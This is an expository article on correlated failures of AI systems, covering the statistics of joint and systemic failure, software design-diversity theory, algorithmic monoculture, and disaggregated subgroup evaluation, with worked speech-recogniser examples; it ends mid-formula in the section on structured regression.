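# Correlated failures of AI systems across regions and user groups

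## What correlated failures are and how they differ from isolated errors

Developers usually describe an AI system's reliability by its error rate, the share of cases on which it fails, but this rate does not show how the failures are distributed. Failures are correlated when they affect the same cases, people or moments more often than they would if each occurred independently. An isolated error does not make another error more likely, either by another system or for a similar user. If a lorry drowns out one word of a phone call, the caller repeats the word and the speech recogniser gets it right. But if the recogniser was trained without recordings of the caller's accent, it will probably fail on the second attempt too, and for neighbours who share the accent. A rival product trained on the same recordings may do no better.

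Suppose that ten people each try three speech recognisers, A, B and C, and that each recogniser fails two of them. In the table below, a 1 marks each failure. On the left, the recognisers all fail the same two people, and on the right they fail different people.

| Caller | Same callers: A | B | C | Different callers: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
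| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every product has a 20% error rate in both halves of the table, but callers 1 and 2 have no working product on the left, while everyone has at least two on the right. A table like this, with one row per person or case and one column per system, is called a failure matrix. The term comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), a large audit of commercial systems that makes the same point with three firms and ten job candidates. A joint failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same case. The failure is systemic if every system in the set fails on that case, so that its row contains only 1s.

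Some joint failures would occur by chance, so the observed number is usually compared with the independence baseline, the rate of joint failure expected if the systems failed independently at their measured error rates. For all three recognisers, the baseline is the product of their error rates, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8% of callers. The same reasoning gives the expected share of callers for whom none, exactly one or exactly two of the recognisers would fail.

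| Products that fail the caller | Same callers | Independent failures | Different callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 51.2% | 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |

Excess joint failure is the observed rate minus the baseline. It is 19.2 percentage points when the products fail the same callers and −0.8 points when they fail different ones. Systems can therefore have a lower joint failure rate than independence predicts if one works for the callers another fails.

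*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the observed rate of shared failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, whereas others subtract the expected rate. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together exactly as often as independence predicts. For the callers on the left, the ratio would be 25 (20% over 0.8%). The ratio can reveal a few badly served people even when the systems are accurate overall, but it can also make a small excess look alarming. If three products each failed the same 1% of callers, the ratio would be 10,000, although the excess would be just under one percentage point. The measure can also be applied to human decision-makers. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, hiring managers who share the same biases can also reject the same applicants.

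People use "correlated failure" for at least three different situations. Each situation requires different data, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### One system, many similar users

If a bank uses a single speech recogniser on its phone line and each of 10,000 callers has a 1% chance of a failed call, the bank should expect 100 failures. Correlation between the failures doesn't change this expected number, but it does change how far the actual number may be from it.

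Write n for the number of users, p for each user's chance of failure and ρ for the correlation between the failures of any two users. When ρ is 0, one user's failure gives no information about another's, and when it is 1 they always fail or succeed together. A single user contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, and n users contribute np(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of users then adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The total is

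np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, write in a slightly different arrangement for correlated yes/no events in general, among them loan defaults and failures of storage nodes.

For the bank, np(1 − p) is 99. If the failures are independent, this is the variance, so the standard deviation is about 10 and the bank can plan for roughly 80 to 120 failed calls. Even a small correlation changes this. If ρ is 0.01, the bracketed term becomes 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, which raises the variance to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100.

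The correlation matters this much because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. Medical statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect and use it when a trial assigns treatments to whole groups of patients. For the same ρ of 0.01, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives standard error multipliers of 1.04 for groups of 10, 1.41 for groups of 100 and 3.31 for groups of 1,000.

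Adding customers does not eliminate the problem. Dividing the variance of the number of failures by n² gives the variance of the failure rate, which is ρp(1 − p) plus a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) derives this minimum variance for pools of loans. In the bank's case, the standard deviation stays at about one percentage point around an average failure rate of 1%, whether the bank has ten thousand customers or ten million.

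The beta-binomial model, which Hisakado and colleagues also analyse, is a standard way to represent such a correlation. In this model, the customers share an uncertain failure rate. With the bank's numbers, it gives about a one in ten chance of fewer than 10 failures and about a one in twenty chance of more than 300. If the failures were independent, 300 would be twenty standard deviations above the mean.

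In this pattern, failures are correlated between users of one system because of something those users have in common. The formula applies the same correlation to every pair of users, but in practice the correlation is likely to be concentrated in subgroups defined by region, language, demographic trait or a combination of these. A frequent source is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. For example, if a company trains a recogniser on recordings from one country and sells it in another, all its new customers are exposed to the same shift.

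### Several systems, the same users

Here the correlation runs between systems, from case to case: does a failure by A on a given caller make a failure by B on that caller more likely? For two systems there is an exact answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint failure as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is now the correlation between the two systems' failures. The first term is the independence baseline and the second is the excess. In the opening example, any two products that fail the same callers have a ρ of 1 and a joint failure rate of 0.04 + 0.16 = 20%. For products that fail different callers ρ is −0.25, and the two terms cancel.

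The error rates also limit how often two systems can fail together. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, or fall below the larger of zero and p₁ + p₂ − 1. Gorbett and colleagues use the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of cases, but the maximum is 5%, so the overlap can be ten times the baseline without any change in either system's accuracy. At that maximum, the worse system fails on every case the better one gets wrong, yet ρ is only about 0.69. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that using the worse system as a backup helps no one.

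With three or more systems, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three speech recognisers each have a 20% error rate and every pair is uncorrelated, so that each pair fails together on 4% of callers. All three could still fail together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of callers, and the upper limit is five times the 0.8% expected if their errors were fully independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. In one test, all 67 language models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The rate of systemic failure also limits the gain from switching or voting between systems, because neither can produce a right answer when every system is wrong.

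The best-known worry about this pattern is algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single pathogen can destroy. Bommasani and colleagues extended it to similar algorithms, such as those that share training data. Some later work includes shared failures in the definition. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) define monoculture as the tendency of models with shared components to fail on the same inputs. It is clearer to separate shared algorithms from shared failures, because whether the first produces the second is a question for evidence. Cohen and colleagues are concerned that a person who applies to several lenders may in effect get little more than one try.

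Shared failures do not always increase the number of people left with nothing. A speech recogniser that works for one caller can still work for others, but a job can go to only one candidate. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many.

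Two systems can also fail the same subgroup without failing the same people. Suppose twenty callers speak a dialect and two recognisers each fail ten of them. If both fail the same ten, those callers have no alternative, but if each fails a different ten, every caller has one recogniser that works. Both recognisers have a 50% error rate for the dialect in either case, so subgroup error rates can't distinguish the two cases, although the failure matrix can.

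### Many places, the same moment

A hundred call centres each lose their speech recogniser for one hour in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that two particular centres are both down in a given hour is one in a million, and a centre whose recogniser is down can pass its calls to another. If all hundred depend on one supplier whose service stops, they go down in the same hour, even though each centre's availability is still 99.9%.

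In this pattern, centres in different places tend to fail at the same times. A failure matrix for it would have a row for each hour and a column for each centre. The callers need not have anything in common, and service returns for all of them once the supplier fixes the fault. A recogniser that cannot handle an accent, by contrast, keeps failing the same people. One event can fit more than one pattern. For example, if a faulty update breaks recognition of one language for every company that bought the product, it harms one subgroup in many places at once.

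A correlated failure produced by one shared cause, such as the same training data, model, supplier or update, is a common-mode failure, though engineers do not agree on the term. The standards body IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) defines common cause failures as failures of multiple items, otherwise considered independent, from a single cause. It defines common mode failures as different items failing in the same way, possibly from different causes. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry that follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, however, requires a single event or cause. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, from a drilling-industry glossary, adds that the failures must occur within a relatively short time and must not be consequences of one another, which rules out a cascade in which one centre's breakdown overloads the next.

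### The same case or the same wrong answer

Two speech recognisers fail jointly if both mishear "fifteen". If one returns "fifty" and the other "fifth", a program that compares their outputs will detect the disagreement and can ask the caller to repeat the word. If both return "fifty", the program will not detect the error.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) separate how often two models fail together from how often they fail in the same way. The first measure is the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. The second is the probability that, when both are wrong, their answers match. Multiplying the two gives the rate of matching errors among all cases where at least one model is wrong. In a yes/no decision, the second probability is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer.

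How often models all fail the same question and how often they choose the same wrong answer can differ widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions. There were only five questions that every model got wrong. But when models did get a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't give a chance rate. For comparison, two models choosing at random among a question's three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

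### Shared cause and shared difficulty

Excess joint failure shows that failures cluster, but not why. Suppose that a fifth of callers are on bad lines, that each of three speech recognisers fails half of these callers and one in eight of the rest, and that within each group the recognisers fail independently. Each has an overall error rate of 20%, as before, but all three fail together on 2.7% of callers, more than three times the baseline of 0.8%. The recognisers have nothing in common except that bad lines are hard for all of them. If the cause were instead a dialect missing from training recordings that all three companies bought, the failure matrix could look exactly the same. But a fourth recogniser trained on other recordings would help the dialect speakers, and would probably do little for people on bad lines.

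Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that item difficulty, meaning how likely a typical system from the population under study is to fail on a case, could instead explain much of the apparent dependence between failures. Toups and colleagues deliberately leave difficulty out of their baseline because what is hard for one class of models or people may be easy for another. That choice is reasonable for counting people without a working product, but it is a poor basis for blaming a shared supplier or dataset.

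The test can also be at fault. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists three things that would each make models err on the same items: knowledge acquired from similar text, properties of the items, and mistakes in the answer key. Of the five Colombian questions that every model missed, Manrique and colleagues judge that one depended on a document the models never received, one was ambiguous, and one turned on contested doctrine. In the other two, the models tended to pass over a "both" or "none" option for a more concrete one. The missing document would have stopped any system, but the neglect of "both" and "none" could well come from something the models share.

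## Theory: why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Systems can fail together even if their developers share no data, code or staff, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report for the US space agency NASA. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computer take a majority vote on the results. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts tend to wear out independently, and it seemed reasonable to expect the same of programs written by teams that never spoke to each other.

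### Uneven difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that teams might write for a given task. For an input x, they define its item difficulty, θ(x), as the share of these programs that fail on it. If two teams' programs are independent random draws from this population, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The programs therefore fail independently on any single input.

But users supply many different inputs, so the overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all of them, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. Writing E for this average and Var for the variance,

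E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The average E[θ] is the error rate of a typical program, so two programs that failed independently would both fail at a rate of E[θ]². The actual joint failure rate exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty θ. That variance is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

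Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails on 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%, although neither coin affects the other.

If one program fails on an input, the chance that a second also fails is the rate of joint failure divided by E[θ], which equals E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The second term appears because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to hardware, such as an emergency cooling system with two pumps. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of that type. In the extreme case, every pump fails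 in the same 10% of conditions and none fails in the rest, so a second pump adds nothing. If each pump instead had a 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, both would fail only 1% of the time.

Littlewood also reverses the roles of pump and environment. A pump that fails in one environment is probably weak, so it is more likely to fail in the next, as long as repairs only restore it to its earlier state.

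Programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than independence would predict, depending on how unevenly their failures are spread across inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A typical program fails only 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the rate in the example is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Once one program has failed, the second has a 64% chance of failing as well.

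When some inputs are harder than others, a majority vote also needs more programs to reach a given reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of programs fail. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. On inputs where 60% of programs fail, adding more programs to the vote even makes a wrong majority more likely.

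These results are averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have produced. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare such a pair to getting two heads in two tosses of a coin, which does not show that the coin is biased.

### Two groups of users

The same formula applies when the difficulty depends on who the user is. Suppose 90% of a bank's callers speak the majority dialect and 10% a minority one. Each speech recogniser on the market fails for 2% of majority callers and 30% of minority callers, and within each group the recognisers fail independently.

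| Recognisers that fail the caller | Majority callers | Minority callers | All callers | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given recogniser | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | – |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 9% | 0.94% | 0.23% |
| All of three | 0.0008% | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.01% |

Two recognisers, each with a 4.8% error rate, fail together four times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and 96% of the callers they both fail belong to the minority. With two groups, the variance in error rate between them is the product of their population shares and the square of the gap between their error rates. This is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.28², or 0.71 percentage points, which accounts for the whole excess. Halving the gap would cut the excess by three quarters, because the gap is squared.

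A backup reduces failures for both groups, but by a much larger proportion for the majority. Minority callers are 15 times as likely as majority callers to have one recogniser fail them, 225 times as likely to have two fail, and 3,375 times as likely to have three fail. A bank that looked only at the overall failure rate would see a second recogniser cut it from 4.8% to 0.94%, but both would still fail for 9% of minority callers.

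Analysing the two groups separately would show no excess joint failure in either. But real groups are rarely so uniform. Suppose each recogniser fails on 50% of minority callers with strong accents and 10% of those with mild ones, and the two kinds of caller are equally common. The minority error rate is still 30%, but the recognisers now fail together on 13% of minority callers instead of 9%. Littlewood and colleagues split the excess into a part that comes from differences between classes of input and a part that remains within them. They expect the second part to be positive in most cases. Multiplying the systems' error rates within each subgroup and averaging the results, weighted by subgroup size, therefore tends to give a minimum for joint failure.

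### Systems with different weaknesses

So far, every system has found the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for two development methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or tests. Each method has its own difficulty function, and a program from each will fail together at the rate

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

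The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, but it can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The bank could use this by pairing its first recogniser with one that fails on 5% of majority callers and 3% of minority callers. The new recogniser has the same overall error rate of 4.8%, but both would fail on only 0.18% of callers. That is below the baseline of 0.23% and about a fifth of the 0.94% for two recognisers of the original kind. If the second recogniser instead failed on 4.8% of callers in each group, the joint failure rate would equal the baseline, however uneven the first recogniser was.

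A mixed pair can't fail jointly more often than the average of the two same-method pairs, since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, but it can fail jointly more often than the better of those pairs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may also be much less reliable. If the second recogniser failed 30% of callers in each group, its failures would be independent of the first one's, but both would fail on 1.44% of callers, a higher rate than for two of the original recognisers.

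Negative covariance does occur, but developers have little reason to count on it. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one set of experimental programs and a negative correlation in another, a case the review calls rather contrived. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes negative covariance between individual faults in nuclear reactor shutdown programs. One program's fault only ever produced a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two could not fail on the same input.

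Bishop also describes a source of positive correlation that comes from the structure of the task rather than from programmers finding the same things hard. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in checking one condition affects the output only when all the others are absent, because otherwise one of them sets off the alarm anyway. If the others are all absent on 1% of inputs, two programs with independent internal mistakes will fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent too.

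### Learning from the same data

Eckhardt and Lee assume that teams write their programs independently. But developers of machine-learning systems may train on the same data, which adds a second reason for their systems to fail together. Cohen and colleagues ask whether k developers who share one dataset can build k accurate systems that fail together about as rarely as they would if each developer had its own dataset.

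Cohen and colleagues study yes/no decisions that have a definite right answer, using the standard framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives a random sample of examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a system whose error rate is within ε of the best available. The conjunctive error for a person x is 1 if all k systems are wrong about x, which is a systemic failure, and 0 otherwise. Cohen and colleagues call the probability of such a failure for a given person the individual monoculture error, and its average over the population the expected monoculture error. Both account for chance in the choice of dataset and in training.

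The baseline is q_x, the probability that a single training run on a random dataset produces a system that is wrong about x. Systems trained on k independent datasets would all be wrong about x with probability q_x to the power k. Cohen and colleagues concentrate on people for whom q_x is below one half, because retraining cannot help someone if every run produces a system that is wrong about them. If some rule the learner could choose is always right, q_x is below one half for at least 1 − 2(ε + δ) of the population, which is 96% when ε and δ are both 1%. But the other 4% could all belong to one small dialect group, so the guarantee may leave out the people with the most to lose.

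Systems trained on a shared dataset can all be wrong about the same person for two reasons. The dataset may be unrepresentative for that person, so that nearly every training run on it gets them wrong. Or the failure may come from randomness in training, such as the order in which the learner processes the examples. In that case many runs on the same dataset would get the person right, so retraining with a new random seed (the number that fixes these chance choices) can help.

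#### A group missing from the data

If the failure comes from the sample, only more data will help. Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing a person's individual monoculture error to γ can require t times as much data as ordinary accuracy does, where t grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for every task or person.

The proof uses a population of many equally common types of people, exactly one of which should be accepted. If the dataset happens to contain nobody of that type, every example in it is labeled "no", and the learner cannot tell which of the unseen types should be accepted. A system that accepted many types would be inaccurate, so each system can accept only a few. More likely than not, none of the k systems will accept the right type, and they will all reject the same qualified people.

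A rare subgroup can suffer the same fate. If it makes up a share p of the population and the dataset holds m randomly chosen examples, the chance that none of them comes from the subgroup is

(1 − p)^m.

For a subgroup of one person in a thousand, this probability is about 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. Reducing it by another factor of ten takes about 2,300 more examples. It does not depend on the number of systems, so a hundred lenders that train on the same dataset offer no more protection than one.

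The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that one example is enough for a learner to recognise a group, but the learner may need several. With 5,000 examples, there is a 97% chance that fewer than ten come from the subgroup. The calculation also assumes random sampling. If a company records only callers in one country, a dialect spoken only elsewhere will not appear, however many recordings the company collects.

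#### What retraining can achieve

Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data can work for failures caused by internal randomness if the learner is replicable. A learner is ρ-replicable if, with its random seed held fixed, it produces the same system from two independent datasets with probability at least 1 − ρ. The result also holds under pointwise replicability, a weaker condition that requires only that the two systems give the same answer for any given person.

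It seems odd that a demand for consistency should produce variety. To see why it can, imagine a table with a row for each random seed and a column for each possible dataset, in which every cell records whether the resulting system is right about x. Replicability makes each row nearly uniform. If a single run is wrong with probability q_x, at most a share 2q_x of the rows can be mostly wrong. A typical column must then be mostly right as well, so on a typical dataset a new seed will usually give the right answer. With probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the chance that k runs with new seeds are all wrong is at most

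(2q_x + √ρ)^k.

If q_x is 5% for a person, there are three developers, and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets the chance that all three systems fail this person is at most 0.8%. With three independent datasets, the chance would be 0.0125%. The bound does not cover the remaining datasets, which could be up to 10% of the total, and allowing for them raises the guaranteed limit on the overall rate to about 11%. That limit is not useful here, because all three systems cannot fail the person more often than a single one does, which is 5% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.0001 lowers the limit to 1.1%, but the data that a pointwise replicable learner needs grows roughly with 1/ρ² at the least, so the learner would need several thousand times as much.

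Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data among developers, unless a developer needs replicability for other reasons. If each developer trains on a separate part, the systems' failures for a given person are independent. When some available rule is always right, two systems trained on separate halves have an expected joint failure rate of order d/n, where n is the number of examples in each half and d measures how flexible the learner's family of rules is. Under the same condition, training one system on all the data and using it twice can leave an error of order (d/n) log(n/d), so splitting the data gains only a logarithmic factor.

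When no available rule is perfect, the guarantee becomes much weaker. The probability that two systems trained on separate samples both fail is the average of q_x² over the population, which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with q_x in place of θ(x). If the average error is 4.8%, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0.23% to 4.8%, depending on how unevenly errors are spread across cases. Splitting the data removes the dependence caused by a shared sample, but not the dependence caused by some cases being harder for both systems.

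Splitting the data among developers also does not make it less likely that all their systems fail on the missing subgroup, and it makes each system less reliable for that group. Suppose that five developers divide 5,000 examples equally and that one example is enough to learn about the group. Each developer then has a 37% chance of having no example from the group, but all five lack one only if the original 5,000 contained none, so the chance of that is still 0.7%.

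#### Shared components

Developers may also adapt the same pretrained model, often called a backbone, to their own purposes. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a backbone can only raise the chance that all the systems fail a given person, and that the increase depends on how much backbones differ in quality for that person. Suppose that one backbone in ten has a blind spot for a caller's dialect, so that each system built on it fails the caller 90% of the time, while systems built on the others fail 1% of the time. Three firms that each chose a backbone separately would all fail the caller about 0.1% of the time. If they shared one, they would all fail the caller about 7.3% of the time. Repeating only the final stage of training will not generally remove a blind spot in the backbone.

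A shared component can also make the errors identical. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes two programs, built on different technology, that compared two satellite catalogues and checked each other's counts. They agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. In the worst case, both reported 932 disagreements between the catalogues where there were about 220, because both had imported the same list of definitions, which included a misreading of one catalogue's status codes. Either program could have avoided relying on that list by working from the catalogue's own documentation and histories. Rovai then showed the original code to three language models and asked for an independent check. Of the 75 programs they produced, 72 repeated the wrong count.

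### What the formulas leave open

None of these results shows how often its conditions hold in deployed systems. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they invented distributions that seemed plausible. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(x) for even one input would take many independently developed programs, whereas a real project has two or three. Researchers can now put the same question to dozens of language models and count how many fail. But those models may share training data, so the count may not measure difficulty alone.

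The results of Cohen and colleagues depend on facts about particular datasets. Applying the missing-subgroup formula requires knowing how common the group is, how many examples the developer collected and whether the sampling was random. The analysis also leaves out uncertain or mistaken labels, which Cohen and colleagues note could make systems fail together.

Testing can fill part of the gap, but not for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two of them failed together once in ten million hours, that would be a thousand times more often than independence predicts. Yet a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Systems with error rates of several per cent are much easier to check. In a test of 10,000 of the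 bank's callers, independence would predict about 23 joint failures and the two-group example would predict about 94, a difference far too large to be chance. The result would still apply only to callers like those in the test.

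## Subgroup evaluation: measuring failure by region, language and demographic group

A test of the bank's callers reveals a dialect problem only if the testers know who speaks the dialect and count those callers' failures separately. Subgroup evaluation, also called disaggregated evaluation, means reporting performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for it with a test set of 90 people from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second is 90% accurate overall.

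### Choosing groups, metrics and data

Evaluators first decide which groups to compare. Looking at one trait at a time can hide a failure that affects a combination of traits. Suppose a speech recogniser fails for 20% of women who speak dialect A and 20% of men who speak dialect B, but for nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, men and speakers of each dialect.

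*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on survey respondents simulated by language models, recommends defining the groups before seeing any results. Otherwise evaluators can redraw the groups until a gap appears or disappears. Barocas and colleagues call a study confirmatory if it tests a hypothesis stated in advance and exploratory if it only looks for possible gaps. They consider most well-known subgroup evaluations exploratory.

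Many datasets don't record people's traits, so evaluators may have to guess them from names or photographs. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that inaccurate guesses bias the measured gap between groups. For example, suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 10% and 30%, and one person in five, chosen at random from each group, is mislabeled. The measured rates will be 14% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

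The next choice is the metric. If a face recognition system controls an office door, a false negative locks out an employee and a false positive lets in a stranger. A report that gives only one of the two error rates will miss any disparity between groups in the other. A metric may also cover only part of the system. Barocas and colleagues point out that a system can identify a face only after a detector has found it. A test that uses only photographs in which the detector succeeded leaves out everyone whose face it missed.

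The test data can hide failures too. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will understate the gap. Test data can also produce a gap that looks demographic but has another cause. When the US standards institute NIST tested face recognition systems, it found more false negatives for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that this might be because the time between the two photographs in each pair differed across groups. Errors in the questions or answer key can have a similar effect. For example, a mistranslated question can make a model look weak in one language.

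Evaluators then sort the test cases by group, calculate each group's error rate with a confidence interval, and compare the rates. There are three common ways to compare them:

- The gap is the difference between two groups' rates. It shows how many more people per hundred the system fails in one group, but it can look small when errors are rare. With false negative rates of 1% and 10%, the gap is only 9 points.
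- The ratio is 10 in the same example, which makes the disparity obvious. But it would also be 10 for rates of 0.01% and 0.1%. It depends on the metric as well, because the corresponding success rates of 99% and 90% have a ratio of only 1.1.
- The worst group's error rate shows how badly the system can treat a group, and tests under distribution shift often report the worst region's score for this reason. It gives no information about the other groups, and it is the figure that chance distorts most.

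A gap between groups can also close because the system got worse for the group it used to serve well, so any comparison should include each group's failure rate.

### Small groups

If a system makes three errors among 30 people, its measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%. With 30 errors among 300 people, it would run from about 7% to 14%. Comparisons between small groups are even less certain. If a second group of 30 had nine errors, three times as many as the first, the interval for the difference in error rates would still run from just below zero to 39 percentage points. Kutzner and colleagues conclude that a subgroup of 30 cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

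Even if a system makes no errors on a subgroup of 30 people, its true error rate for that subgroup could be as high as 11%. The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate intervals by repeatedly resampling the test data, would not show this uncertainty, because every resample would also contain no errors. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small samples.

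Combining traits quickly produces small groups. Five traits with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 groups, so a test of 10,000 people would have fewer than ten per group on average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set contains 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of these older women are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and race or ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients.

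Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category. *meval* (2025) describes a software toolbox for subgroup analysis that lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many traits they combine. These limits avoid meaningless estimates, but they also leave out the people evaluators know least about.

When an evaluation compares many small groups, some will show high error rates by chance. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of 20 groups, and the test includes 30 people from each. There is a 78% chance that at least one group will have a measured error rate of 20% or more. Testing all 1,024 cells at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 51 false alarms even if the system served every cell equally well.

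Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that many common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average for this reason. One remedy is to estimate how much of the variation is noise and subtract it. For K groups, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives the corrected variance as

observed variance of the K error rates − (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ²,

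where σ̂ₖ is the standard error of group k's rate. In the example with 20 groups, the two terms would be equal on average, correctly leaving no variation between groups. Lum and colleagues developed a related correction and applied it to a real dataset. The differences between groups had been statistically significant, but after the correction they no longer were.

The number of people tested can also be much smaller than the number of test cases. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition dataset with 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. If any two clips from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be about 9, and the dataset would carry as much information as about 480 independent clips. Herlihy and colleagues first treated every clip as independent and found that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.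 The evidence for this extra effect disappeared when they averaged each speaker's clips before the analysis, although the separate effects remained.

### Borrowing strength from related groups

The test set contains only six Hispanic women over 80, which is too few to tell much about how well a system serves them. But it also contains hundreds of other women over 80, as well as younger Hispanic women and Hispanic men. Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, uses data from these related groups to improve the estimate.

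The method starts with the ordinary estimate for each group a, written Z_a, which is just the rate measured in that group's own data. It then fits a model in which the group's true rate is

μ_a = θ₀ + θ · φ_a.

Here θ₀ is a constant shared by all groups, φ_a is a list of the group's features and θ contains an adjustment for each feature. For the diabetes data, the list has ten indicators for single traits, such as being over 80, and 32 for exact combinations of traits. It also has seven averages that describe the group's patients, such as how often they had been in hospital the year before. The fitting procedure chooses the values that minimise

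Σ (θ₀ + θ · φ_a − Z_a)² / σ_a² + λ Σ |θ_j|.

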